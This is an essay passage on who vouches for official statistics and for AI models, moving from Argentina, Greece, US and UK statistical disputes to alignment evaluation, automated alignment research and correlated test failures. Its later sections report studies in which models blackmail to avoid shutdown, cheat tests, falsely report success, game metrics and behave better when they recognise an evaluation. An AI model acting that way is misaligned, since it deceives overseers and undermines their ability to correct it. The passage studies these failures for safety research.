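Gennari and Kalamvrezos Navarro work for one of the agencies, and countries have a case too. A modelled estimate may rest on very little local data, and a government has to answer for it at home. In its review of the past decade, IAEG-SDGs found that many statistical offices still have limited visibility into how agencies change their data before releasing them. Countries should therefore see an estimate before the public does and be able to attach objections. Neither requires a veto, and the committee's rejected proposal seems the better rule.

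Treating silence as agreement has also caused problems. Several countries complained formally that agencies were using the rule to bypass their statistical offices. Gennari and Kalamvrezos Navarro report that many agencies responded by publishing only the estimates that countries had explicitly approved, and coverage fell sharply. Silence is also weak evidence of approval. Fewer than 60 per cent of offices had named a contact person for SDG data, and IAEG-SDGs cites out-of-date mailing lists as one reason for poor response. Some offices reply only to say that they cannot validate the estimate. They may well be right, because a small office may have nobody who understands a model of fish stocks.

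FAO still sends its estimates to countries for validation (Kalamvrezos Navarro, 2022, *SDG indicators under FAO custodianship*). The 2019 paper proposed a shared system in which countries could view their pending estimates in the UN database and reply through a standard web form. Fewer emails would be lost, but countries could still veto the estimates.

### Argentina: outsiders were right for years

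In early 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index, Graciela Bevacqua, who had resisted pressure over how her team compiled it. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation of about 20 per cent a year between 2007 and 2011, while the official rate was about 8 per cent. The same method gave results close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, so the method probably did not cause the gap in Argentina.

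The government had a financial motive because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the index. At 8 per cent a year, prices rise by 36 per cent over four years, and at 20 per cent they slightly more than double. A bondholder compensated at the official rate would have lost about a third of their money's buying power.

Argentina had no independent regulator that could withdraw approval from the official inflation index. Private economists published their own estimates until the government began fining them in 2011. Opposition members of Congress, who were harder to punish, then published an average of the private figures every month. By 2012 few people who followed Argentina's economy believed the official index.

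In February 2013, six years after Bevacqua's removal, the IMF censured Argentina, the first member it had censured over inaccurate data. The IMF had little leverage because Argentina had repaid all its IMF debt in 2006 and was not asking for a new loan. A new government suspended the index in late 2015 and rebuilt it, and the IMF lifted the censure in November 2016. The outsiders' figures had been right for almost a decade, but they protected only people who were free to choose which figure to use, which excluded bondholders whose contracts named the official index.

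### Greece: Eurostat accepted the figures

Greece's trouble began when earlier officials understated its deficit. In spring 2009 the government forecast that year's deficit at 3.7 per cent of GDP, but by October a new government put it at about 12.5 per cent. Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over the statistical office in August 2010, applied the EU's accounting rules, and that November reported a 2009 deficit of 15.4 per cent. Eurostat had repeatedly published earlier Greek figures with formal reservations, but it accepted Georgiou's without any. Later revisions have changed the 2009 figure very little.

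Greek prosecutors nevertheless charged him with inflating the deficit and so causing the state enormous losses, an offence punishable by up to life in prison. Greece had agreed its first bailout in May 2010, three months before he took the job, but his accusers held that the higher figure had justified harsher austerity. The courts did not drop the main case for good until 2019.

In 2017 a court convicted Georgiou on a lesser charge and gave him a suspended two-year sentence for sending the deficit figure to Eurostat without first submitting it to his board for approval. The European statistical code makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for methods and releases so that nobody can put a figure to a vote. The Greek supreme court upheld the conviction. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found the proceedings unfair because the Greek supreme court had not explained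 why it refused to refer the question to the EU's court.

Eurostat's approval upheld the number but did not protect the man who produced it. A successor who had seen this could reasonably decide to be less thorough, and Eurostat might not notice.

### The United States: the commissioner went, the figures stayed

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged without evidence that the figures were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8. The law gives commissioners a four-year term but allows a president to remove them sooner.

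Large revisions are weak evidence of rigging, because many employers answer the monthly survey late and the bureau revises its estimates as their answers arrive. Commissioners do not compile the figures and see them only when they are nearly final. Once a year the bureau also compares the survey with tax records that cover almost all jobs, so anyone who had doctored the monthly numbers would eventually have to explain the gap.

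The figures the bureau published next are better evidence of its independence than anything its defenders said at the time. In September, under an acting commissioner from its own staff, it reported that employers had added just 22,000 jobs in August and that employment had fallen in June. Four days later, its preliminary comparison with the tax records lowered the job count for the year to March 2025 by 911,000. The president's first choice for commissioner, E. J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had suggested suspending the monthly report. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September, and in January 2026 the president chose an economist from the bureau instead.

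So the commissioner's protection from dismissal failed, but the staff's routines and the check against tax records held. The dismissal could still do damage later. If the bureau reports strong job growth under a commissioner the president chose, some people will doubt the figure even if it is accurate.

The bureau does have a more mundane measurement problem. The Economics Observatory reports that the response rate for the bureau's main household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, has fallen from over 90 per cent in 2010 to below 70 per cent.

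### Britain: a survey that too few people answered

The same problem was much worse in Britain's Labour Force Survey, though there was no suggestion that ministers had interfered. In the early 1990s more than 80 per cent of selected households took part. *We don't know how many people are unemployed* (Curtis, 2026) puts the share at under 60 per cent by 2019 and around 30 per cent at the first interview by 2021, after the pandemic stopped home visits. The overall response rate fell to 12.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2023.

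Low response does its harm through the difference between those who answer and those who don't. If $r$ is the response rate, the error in a simple average is

$$\text{bias}=(1-r)\,(\bar y_{\text{answered}}-\bar y_{\text{silent}})$$

Suppose unemployment is 4 per cent among people who answer a survey and 5 per cent among those who don't. The survey's estimate is 0.2 points too low if 80 per cent of people respond, and almost 0.9 points too low if only 12.7 per cent do, which is enough to mislead a central bank. Statisticians can reduce the error by giving more weight to under-represented groups, such as the young, but this works only if the young people who answer resemble those who don't.

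The Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended its unemployment estimates from the Labour Force Survey in October 2023, and the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) removed their accreditation in November. OSR acted publicly and without political trouble, but by then the response rate had been falling for decades and the ONS had already stopped publishing the estimates, so users had no warning from the accreditation before that.

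Accreditation has since become more informative, as the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) has cancelled or suspended it more often. Cancellations and suspensions rose from 4 in 2023/24 to 16 the next year and 23 the year after. Fourteen of the 16 involved statistics from the Labour Force Survey or a larger survey built on it, including statistics on health and wellbeing. OSR considers the increase partly a good sign, because producers and the regulator are taking the code of practice seriously. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Only 4 of the 23 in the latest year involved those surveys, and 13 came from other problems of quality or method, so the weakness is not confined to one survey.

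The Office for National Statistics (ONS) and its regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), both belong to the UK Statistics Authority. Parallel Parliament's *Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2019) records that in July 2019 the MPs who oversee the Authority recommended splitting it in two. They complained that OSR had never criticised the government for relying on the Retail Prices Index, a flawed measure of inflation. The Cabinet Office's *UKSA Review*, led by the statistician Denise Lievesley, also drew attention to the Authority's combined role as producer and regulator of statistics.

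The committee returned to the Authority in September 2026. MPs described a toxic culture among senior ONS staff around the time that the survey became unreliable, and criticised the Authority's board and the Cabinet Office for failing to act (UK Parliament, *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures*, 2026). The board's chair and the National Statistician had both stepped down during the inquiry. In November the Authority accepted the findings, and it and the government will now review how ONS is led (UK Parliament, *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full*, 2026). A separate regulator might not have acted any sooner, but its board would not also have been responsible for the failing producer.

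The survey is recovering. ONS raised the payment for taking part from £10 to £50 and resumed home visits, and the response rate reached 21.3 per cent in early 2025. Then, in May and June 2026, ONS lost around 1,200 household interviews, 19 per cent of those due in the later rounds of the main sample, because of an error in allocating telephone interviewers. It hopes to switch to a new survey in 2027. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) describe how ONS linked survey answers to tax records to see whether people in work respond at different rates. They think the method needs more work before it can be used in official statistics.

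The survey is still the main source for the unemployment rate, although OSR classes its figures as "official statistics in development". In November 2026 the official rate fell to 4.6 per cent, while payroll records for the same three months showed 32,000 fewer employees. The CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* found that over half of the 18 experts who answered the question had low or very low confidence in the labour market figures. Users still need some estimate of unemployment in the meantime, so the loss of accreditation has served as a warning but has not stopped them from using the figures.

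The stated use of a certificate also matters. The ONS reported in July 2026 that the IMF had accredited British statistics under the most demanding tier of its data standard. That standard mainly covers what countries publish, how promptly and how openly, so British statistics could meet it while the country's best-known labour survey remained unaccredited.

### Who vouches for AI models

AI developers make many claims that somebody might want to certify, such as that a model rarely invents facts or is safe enough to release. The developer is the only one vouching for most of these claims. It designs the tests, runs them and publishes the results with the model. The limit on perplexity that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed would begin the same way, with each company measuring its own models.

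Government institutes provide a partial check. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The institutes can warn a developer or a minister, but they cannot stop a release.

Private evaluators range from charities to commercial testing firms. Anyone can test a released model, but evaluators need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model or a model's full reasoning. When the non-profit METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, and said this was true of none of its other reports. Money can create a similar dependence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch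 disclosed this in December 2024, when OpenAI was announcing a record score on the benchmark. Readers needed to know about these arrangements to judge the results properly, though neither arrangement shows that the results were wrong.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission can enforce these powers by restricting sales and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it can object only afterwards.

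| Who vouches | Independence from the developer | Access | Funding | Power to withhold approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Complete | Its own revenue and investors | Can delay its own release |
| UK and US institutes | High, though they answer to ministers | What the developer agrees to | Taxes | None |
| Private evaluators | Varies | Released models, and more by agreement | Donations and contracts, sometimes from developers | None |
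| European Commission | High | Can demand it by law | Public budget | No prior approval, but can restrict a model later |

Most claims about AI models rest on the developer's word, and the deepest outside checks usually require its consent. A developer that refuses access leaves the same kind of gap as a country that vetoes an estimate, but the gap is harder for the public to see because AI has no equivalent of the UN's list of figures that ought to exist.

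Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress for stronger oversight. None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have dangerous models blocked. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement that none of the parties in the table can impose now. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

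Evaluators who work inside a company could see unreleased models, failed tests and training runs, much of which no outsider sees today. They might also come to share the views of the people they work with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, limits this risk by moving them after at most seven years. Seven years would be far too long in AI, where companies recruit heavily from the small group of people able to do such work. A rule against joining the inspected company soon afterwards would probably matter more than the time limit.

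McEntarfer's dismissal suggests another weakness in the American bills. A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to a president who may want a particular model approved or blocked. Congress would need to make the regulator's head hard to remove, if the courts allow that, and require test results to be published on fixed dates.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. More importantly, the Call does not specify who decides when testing is appropriate. If each developer decides for itself, the promise adds little to the present system.

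### Should AI have a statistical office?

A more ambitious idea is an independent statistical office for AI, with a legal right of access to the leading models, including unreleased ones. It would write its own tests and keep some of the questions secret so that nobody could train on them. It would publish results on dates fixed in advance. Developers could check the results for errors and attach a reply, but the office would not need their permission to publish.

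The best argument for such an office is that the people who rely on claims about AI cannot check them. A hospital choosing between two models has to compare figures from two companies that picked their own tests, probably flattering ones. A common test run by a neutral party would make the figures comparable. Fixed publication dates would also stop a company from hiding a bad result. The Argentine case suggests that outside replication, however good, is not enough where contracts and laws refer to an official figure.

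Opponents can argue that an office would be too slow. Companies replace their models every few months, while Britain has spent years developing a new labour force survey that it hopes to adopt in 2027. If an office took a year to review each model, it would mostly publish results for models that had already been replaced. This is a serious objection to full reviews of each new model, but a weaker one to a standard set of automated tests, which an office could run within days of getting access. Late results also have some value, for instance to a court deciding whether a developer had been negligent.

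Statistical offices have handled payrolls, tax returns and trade secrets for generations, under laws that punish leaks. Such laws allowed ONS to link individual tax records to survey answers. Companies have good reason to protect their models from theft, but these protections make secrecy a less convincing objection to letting a statistical office test them. Secrecy is a bigger problem for publication. An office that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon cannot publish the questions, so outsiders could not replicate the result and would have to trust the office.

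The lack of agreed methods is a much harder objection to answer. A statistical office gives authority to whatever it measures. An official safety score based on a poor test could be worse than no score, because buyers would stop asking questions and developers would train towards it. The error would also spread, since insurers, regulators and hospitals could all rely on the same flawed test. When the Labour Force Survey weakened, statistics on health and wellbeing lost their accreditation too.

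This objection is a better reason to start modestly than to do nothing. OSR's "in development" label lets ONS publish a figure people need while warning them of its shortcomings. An AI office could use the same label for most of its early results and certify only narrow claims with clear procedures, such as how often a model gives wrong drug doses on a random sample of questions that pharmacists have checked. The British experience also suggests that a separate body with its own board and budget should do the certifying, so that the office does not approve its own tests. Private evaluators should keep the right to test the same models and publish different answers.

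For now, a certifying body would have to refuse a developer's request to certify that a model is aligned, but it could approve a statement about how the model behaved in particular tests.

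## When the unmeasured quantity is alignment itself

A certifier can approve a statement about how a model behaved in tests, because somebody can repeat the tests. The claim that a model is aligned also covers what the model would do if it could successfully cause serious harm. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations where an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Testers can't give a model control of a real power grid to see what it does, and if they invent a scenario about one, the model may notice that it isn't real. Evidence about how a model would behave on dangerous inputs therefore has to come from how it behaves on safe ones.

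The difficulty of measuring alignment matters less for today's models than it may later. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, argues that people can still read what current models did and tell whether it was bad, which gives developers a ground truth to work from. Developers would lose that ground truth if a system's actions were too complicated for people to follow.

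### Fuzzy, hard to supervise, unsafe to verify

People who call alignment hard to measure often mean one of three different things.

A task is fuzzy if nobody can write down clear criteria for success. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy, but almost anyone can do it, so developers can easily train a model on people's answers. A task is hard to supervise if people systematically misjudge the answers. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and asking more of them would not have corrected the mistake.

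A task is unsafe to verify if checking the answer could itself cause harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A drug that works in a petri dish may not work in a person, but going straight to tests on patients could kill them. Developers who want an AI that makes money can move fairly smoothly from safe to direct feedback by scoring it on simulated trades, then on real trades, then on the value of a whole company. The risk grows at each step, but a reckless company could survive several failures and learn from them. Alignment may not allow such gradual steps, because developers could not correct the training after a misaligned superintelligence had caused a catastrophe.

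A task can be dangerous to test without being fuzzy, though the note suggests that this danger may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. For example, whether a model would black out a city is a clear question, and everyone would agree on the answer after the test. Better criteria and better judges help with the other two problems but would not make that test safer.

### The argument about automated alignment research

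AI companies hope to hand much of their alignment research to AI agents. The agents would help test and align a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next model. At each step, human and AI researchers would combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

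Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this plan could end with the release of a dangerous model even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it. Their argument, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can safely observe how an advanced model acts when it could do serious harm, so research has to target proxies, such as honesty tests or readings of a model's internal activity.
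2. Somebody then has to judge what each proxy result implies about the real model, and people make systematic errors in such judgements.
3. Somebody also has to combine many results whose errors are correlated, and people are bad at that too.
4. Agents trained on human approval will learn these errors, and the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
5. In most fields trial and error would eventually expose the mistakes, but here the error might be the release of a misaligned model.
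6. A safety assessment could therefore look convincing, survive extensive checking and still be catastrophically wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that this could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. Human researchers make the same kinds of error, so the risk depends largely on whether agents' errors are harder to catch. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would probably not do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents can also produce more papers than anyone has time to read properly, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

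The evidence from existing models is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These results show that agents produce false successes, but they include only the cases researchers caught, so they are little evidence of how many would get past a review.

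Most of the disagreement will probably be about how far developers can rely on trial and error. Physicists believed in the aether for decades without hurting anyone, and experiments eventually corrected them. AI developers can correct some of their mistakes this way too. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update of GPT-4o within days, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that alignment methods can be tested reliably on models weaker than people. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a wrong judgement may cause a tolerable accident before it can cause a disaster. But success with one model is weak evidence about the next if the next is suddenly much better at hiding its faults. Progress so far has been rapid but fairly continuous, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the steps will stay small.

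### Three tests that miss the same fault

Safety tests, like AI judges, can share a blind spot. Suppose a developer has three tests for a dangerous fault, and each misses it one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss the fault one time in a thousand. If the misses have a single cause, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, all three miss it one time in ten.

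Most real cases lie in between. Let $s$ be the share of faulty models that fool all three tests for the same reason, and let $m$ be each test's independent miss rate on the rest. Since each test still misses one fault in ten overall,

$$s+(1-s)\,m=0.1,\qquad P(\text{all three miss})=s+(1-s)\,m^3$$

| Share of faults that fool every test | All three tests miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 per cent | about 1 in 93 |
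| 5 per cent | about 1 in 20 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 10 |

A shared cause that affects only one fault in a hundred makes a joint miss about ten times as common. Adding more tests with the same weakness barely helps, because the chance of a joint miss can't fall below $s$, the share of faults that the shared cause affects.

Suppose the developer put the chance of the fault at 20 per cent before testing, and that sound models always pass. After three passes, the remaining chance is about 1 in 4,000 if the misses are independent, and about 1 in 41 if they share a cause. The test results are identical in both cases. A developer who might release a model at 1 in 4,000 would be reckless to release it at 1 in 41.

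Comparing the tests in pairs can also miss the problem. Suppose each of three tests misses one time in ten, and each pair misses together one time in a hundred, as independent tests would. If the third test also misses whenever two do, all three miss together one time in a hundred, rather than the one in a thousand expected of independent tests. Bowkis and colleagues warn of this kind of hidden dependence, using the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how training shapes a model's character. If the theory is wrong, the ten papers may fail together. The pattern of shared failures can also change without warning, for instance if a new model learns to interfere with its own training and every paper had assumed that it couldn't.

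A developer could estimate the joint miss rate by planting faults in models and running all three tests on them. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the developer would need about 300 planted faults and no joint misses. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, estimated that one high-quality model of this kind had taken 8 to 12 months of one person's work, and that another might take 1.5 to 3 months. At 1.5 months each, 300 would take more than 37 years of labour. AI agents have probably greatly reduced this labour since, but the tests may miss planted faults for different reasons than they miss real ones.

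### How far a good score travels

Developers can only score a model on safe inputs, so they need to know whether a better score means better behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on this question. Some earlier Claude models, when placed in a fictional company, would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured its average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

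| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

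The last two datasets look equally good on the three test scenarios, apart from the cost, but they differed on a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on ethical advice did best of those compared. The advice data was much less like the test scenarios, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it.

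Using training data unlike the test was not enough by itself, however. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. Teaching good reasons seems to have mattered more than the choice of topic. In a related experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, which were not specifically about blackmail, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

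Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its products. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in other ways. Still, it illustrates why Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train against the test, since doing so can remove the warning sign and leave most of the problem.

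These encouraging results also have limits. The audit, too, tests only safe inputs, so the advice data improved a second proxy, and nobody knows how the data affected behaviour on dangerous inputs. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still do harm on its own initiative. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's results and Lindsey's assessment can both be right, because a few carefully built datasets may generalize well while most do not.

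High scores in alignment research can also fail to carry over to other settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant doing as well as if all the labels had been correct. Two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another they found worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods on Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They made only one attempt, and suspect that they had not adapted the method well.

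### Easier tasks and smaller questions

If people can't grade the judgements that matter, developers might train agents on related tasks that people can grade, and rely on the skill carrying over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. Checking whether the skill carried over also requires someone who can grade the new designs, which is the original problem.

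One way round this is to practise on questions that are hard for the grader but have answers that somebody knows. Non-experts could supervise an agent on a task that experts can mark afterwards. Agents could also tackle research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Such experiments could show when skills tend to carry over and which kinds of supervision work. They resemble the validation samples used to correct a poverty map, and they have the same weakness, because the cases people can check may differ from those they can't.

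The other approach is to break a big judgement into parts that people can check. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until their disagreement comes down to a single step, and a person judges only that step. This works best when the answer follows logically from the steps. An overall safety assessment doesn't follow that way, because each part is a probability and the errors are correlated. A person could judge every part correctly and still get the overall assessment wrong by treating the parts as independent, as in the example of the three tests.

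Some parts of the question also remain matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about a large one. Splitting the question still helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Engineers who write safety cases already draw networks of how their evidence depends on other evidence, which at least makes them state the links they know about. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that agents replace a large body of research with a few new experiments designed to capture what it found. People could check these experiments properly and would have fewer correlations to track. A developer could instead ask an agent to pick the most important existing papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

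### Whether a flawed metric is better than none

Many researchers would accept most of this and still want a number to improve. Marks complains that alignment researchers argue about what progress looks like, while people who design AI architectures already know. He proposes planting faults in models, letting AI agents investigate them, and judging a new research tool by how much it raises the agents' success rate. This metric has an advantage over most others because whoever planted the fault knows the right answer.

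*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) provides the best evidence for the optimists. Its agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. They worked against three to five benchmarks for each fault, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed on each benchmark. This discourages narrow fixes, because a method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent.

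For all ten faults, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the open-ended audits. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding, and it suggests that using more than one benchmark is an easy precaution for anyone who trains against a test.

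Anthropic also reports an experiment closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score. The version Anthropic released closed 72 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues reply directly to Bowkis and colleagues. They argue that in their own setting an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, so the agents' errors can't slip past a fallible human judge. This is a good answer for faults that people have already identified and learned to test for, and Chen and colleagues limit their claim to such faults. It doesn't cover faults that nobody has noticed yet, because no benchmark exists for them. People also still had to choose the benchmarks, and they must decide what a better score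 implies for a more capable model.

In a comment on Marks's post, Richard Ngo objects that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He wants young researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, rather than optimise a proxy someone else designed. He argues that Einstein would have got nowhere by trying to raise an agreed score for theories of physics. Marks agrees about bad metrics but thinks his is a good one. He adds that solving a problem nobody else can solve is strong evidence of understanding, and cites the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

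The dispute is mostly about whether planted faults resemble the dangerous ones. Ryan Greenblatt's more precise objection is that simply asking current models works very well because they are bad at keeping secrets, and he doesn't expect questioning to work on the systems that worry him most. Marks himself warns that researchers could end up with tools that work only on planted faults.

The fear that researchers will optimise the metric has already come true with AI agents. In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the correct one, which let them raise their score without solving the problem they had been set. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 search about 1,600 transcripts from the ten-fault study, whose agents ran on the same model, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4 per cent). It probably caught most cases,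 because the agents still tended to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning. That may change, as Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

A flawed metric is still useful for deciding which of two tools to develop further, since a wrong choice mainly wastes some research time. Using the same metric in a safety assessment is much riskier, because an error there could lead developers to release a dangerous model.

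### Where the comparison with official statistics breaks down

Statisticians have met several of these difficulties before. They use indirect evidence, estimating economic growth from night lights and poverty from roofs. Their surveys also miss people in dangerous districts when interviewers can reach only the safe ones. A developer who tests a model only on safe inputs has a more extreme version of this problem, because the sample contains no dangerous cases and reweighting it can't add any. The global estimate of maternal deaths can be no more reliable than the assumptions its parts share, and the same is true of a safety assessment built on ten related papers.

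The comparison fails because testing a model can reduce the misbehaviour being measured. Schools inflate their registers and families hide televisions, but interviewers' visits do not reduce a country's poverty. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses an alignment evaluation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave because it recognised the test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time when researchers suppressed that recognition by altering its internal activity. Developers also train new models partly on the results of old tests, to get better results on later ones.

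The same episode shows an advantage that AI developers have over statisticians. Developers can interfere with a model's internal activity, plant faults, and run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions. A statistical office can't switch off people's awareness of a survey or create a small famine to test whether its interviewers would find it.

Developers assessing a model's alignment have less room for error than statistical offices do. A statistical office that publishes a wrong figure can revise it the next year. India's death registrations for 2021 came out several years late and still narrowed the argument about the pandemic's toll. People can suffer badly from a wrong statistic in the meantime, but the error does not stop anyone from correcting it. Developers have so far been able to withdraw faulty models too, but they might not be able to withdraw one capable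 of resisting them. Revising the safety assessment that wrongly cleared it would then come too late.

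## How hard to optimise what cannot be measured

Governments and AI developers have to act on poor measurements all the time, so they need some rule for how far to trust them. Six rules have serious supporters:

- Maximise the best available estimate.
- Maximise a cautious lower bound.
- Optimise only mildly.
- Keep the objective uncertain and ask people about it.
- Pay for better measurement first.
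- Leave the quantity out of the objective, and protect it with constraints or a human decision.

A decision-maker can combine several of these, and the right mix depends mostly on why the measurement is missing.

### The best-looking of a hundred programmes

Suppose a government must pick one of 100 anti-poverty programmes to run nationwide. A programme's effect is the percentage by which it raises its recipients' consumption. The true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so a programme picked at random would raise consumption by 5% on average. Nobody has surveyed the results, so a statistical model estimates each effect. The model's errors also follow a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6.

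The imputed effects vary partly because the programmes differ and partly because of error. Variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+6^2}$, or about 6.3. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking programme scores about 5 + 2.51 × 6.3, or 21. But real differences account for only 4 of the 40 units of variance. On average only a tenth of the programme's lead over the mean is real, and it truly delivers about 6.6. For any size of error $\sigma$,

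$$\text{score}=5+2.51\sqrt{4+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{true effect}=5+\frac{2.51\times 4}{\sqrt{4+\sigma^2}}$$

| Source of the estimates | Error | Score of the best-looking programme | What it truly delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 6 | 20.9 | 6.6 |
| Survey | 2 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| Perfect measurement | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this kind of disappointment. It occurs even when every individual estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth nothing and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction puts it at 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard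 deviation apart.

### Trusting the best estimate

The government can correct for the curse by shrinking each estimate towards the average before it chooses. Here it would keep a tenth of each programme's difference from the average of 5, so a score of 21 becomes 6.6. If its assumptions are right and it cares only about the average result, no method using the same data does better than picking the programme with the highest shrunken estimate.

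When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change which programme wins. It changes what the government expects from the winner, which matters if the programme is worth its cost at 21 but not at 6.6. Shrinking can change the winner when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, if an imputed score of 15 shrinks to 6 and a surveyed score of 9 shrinks to 7, the surveyed programme should win.

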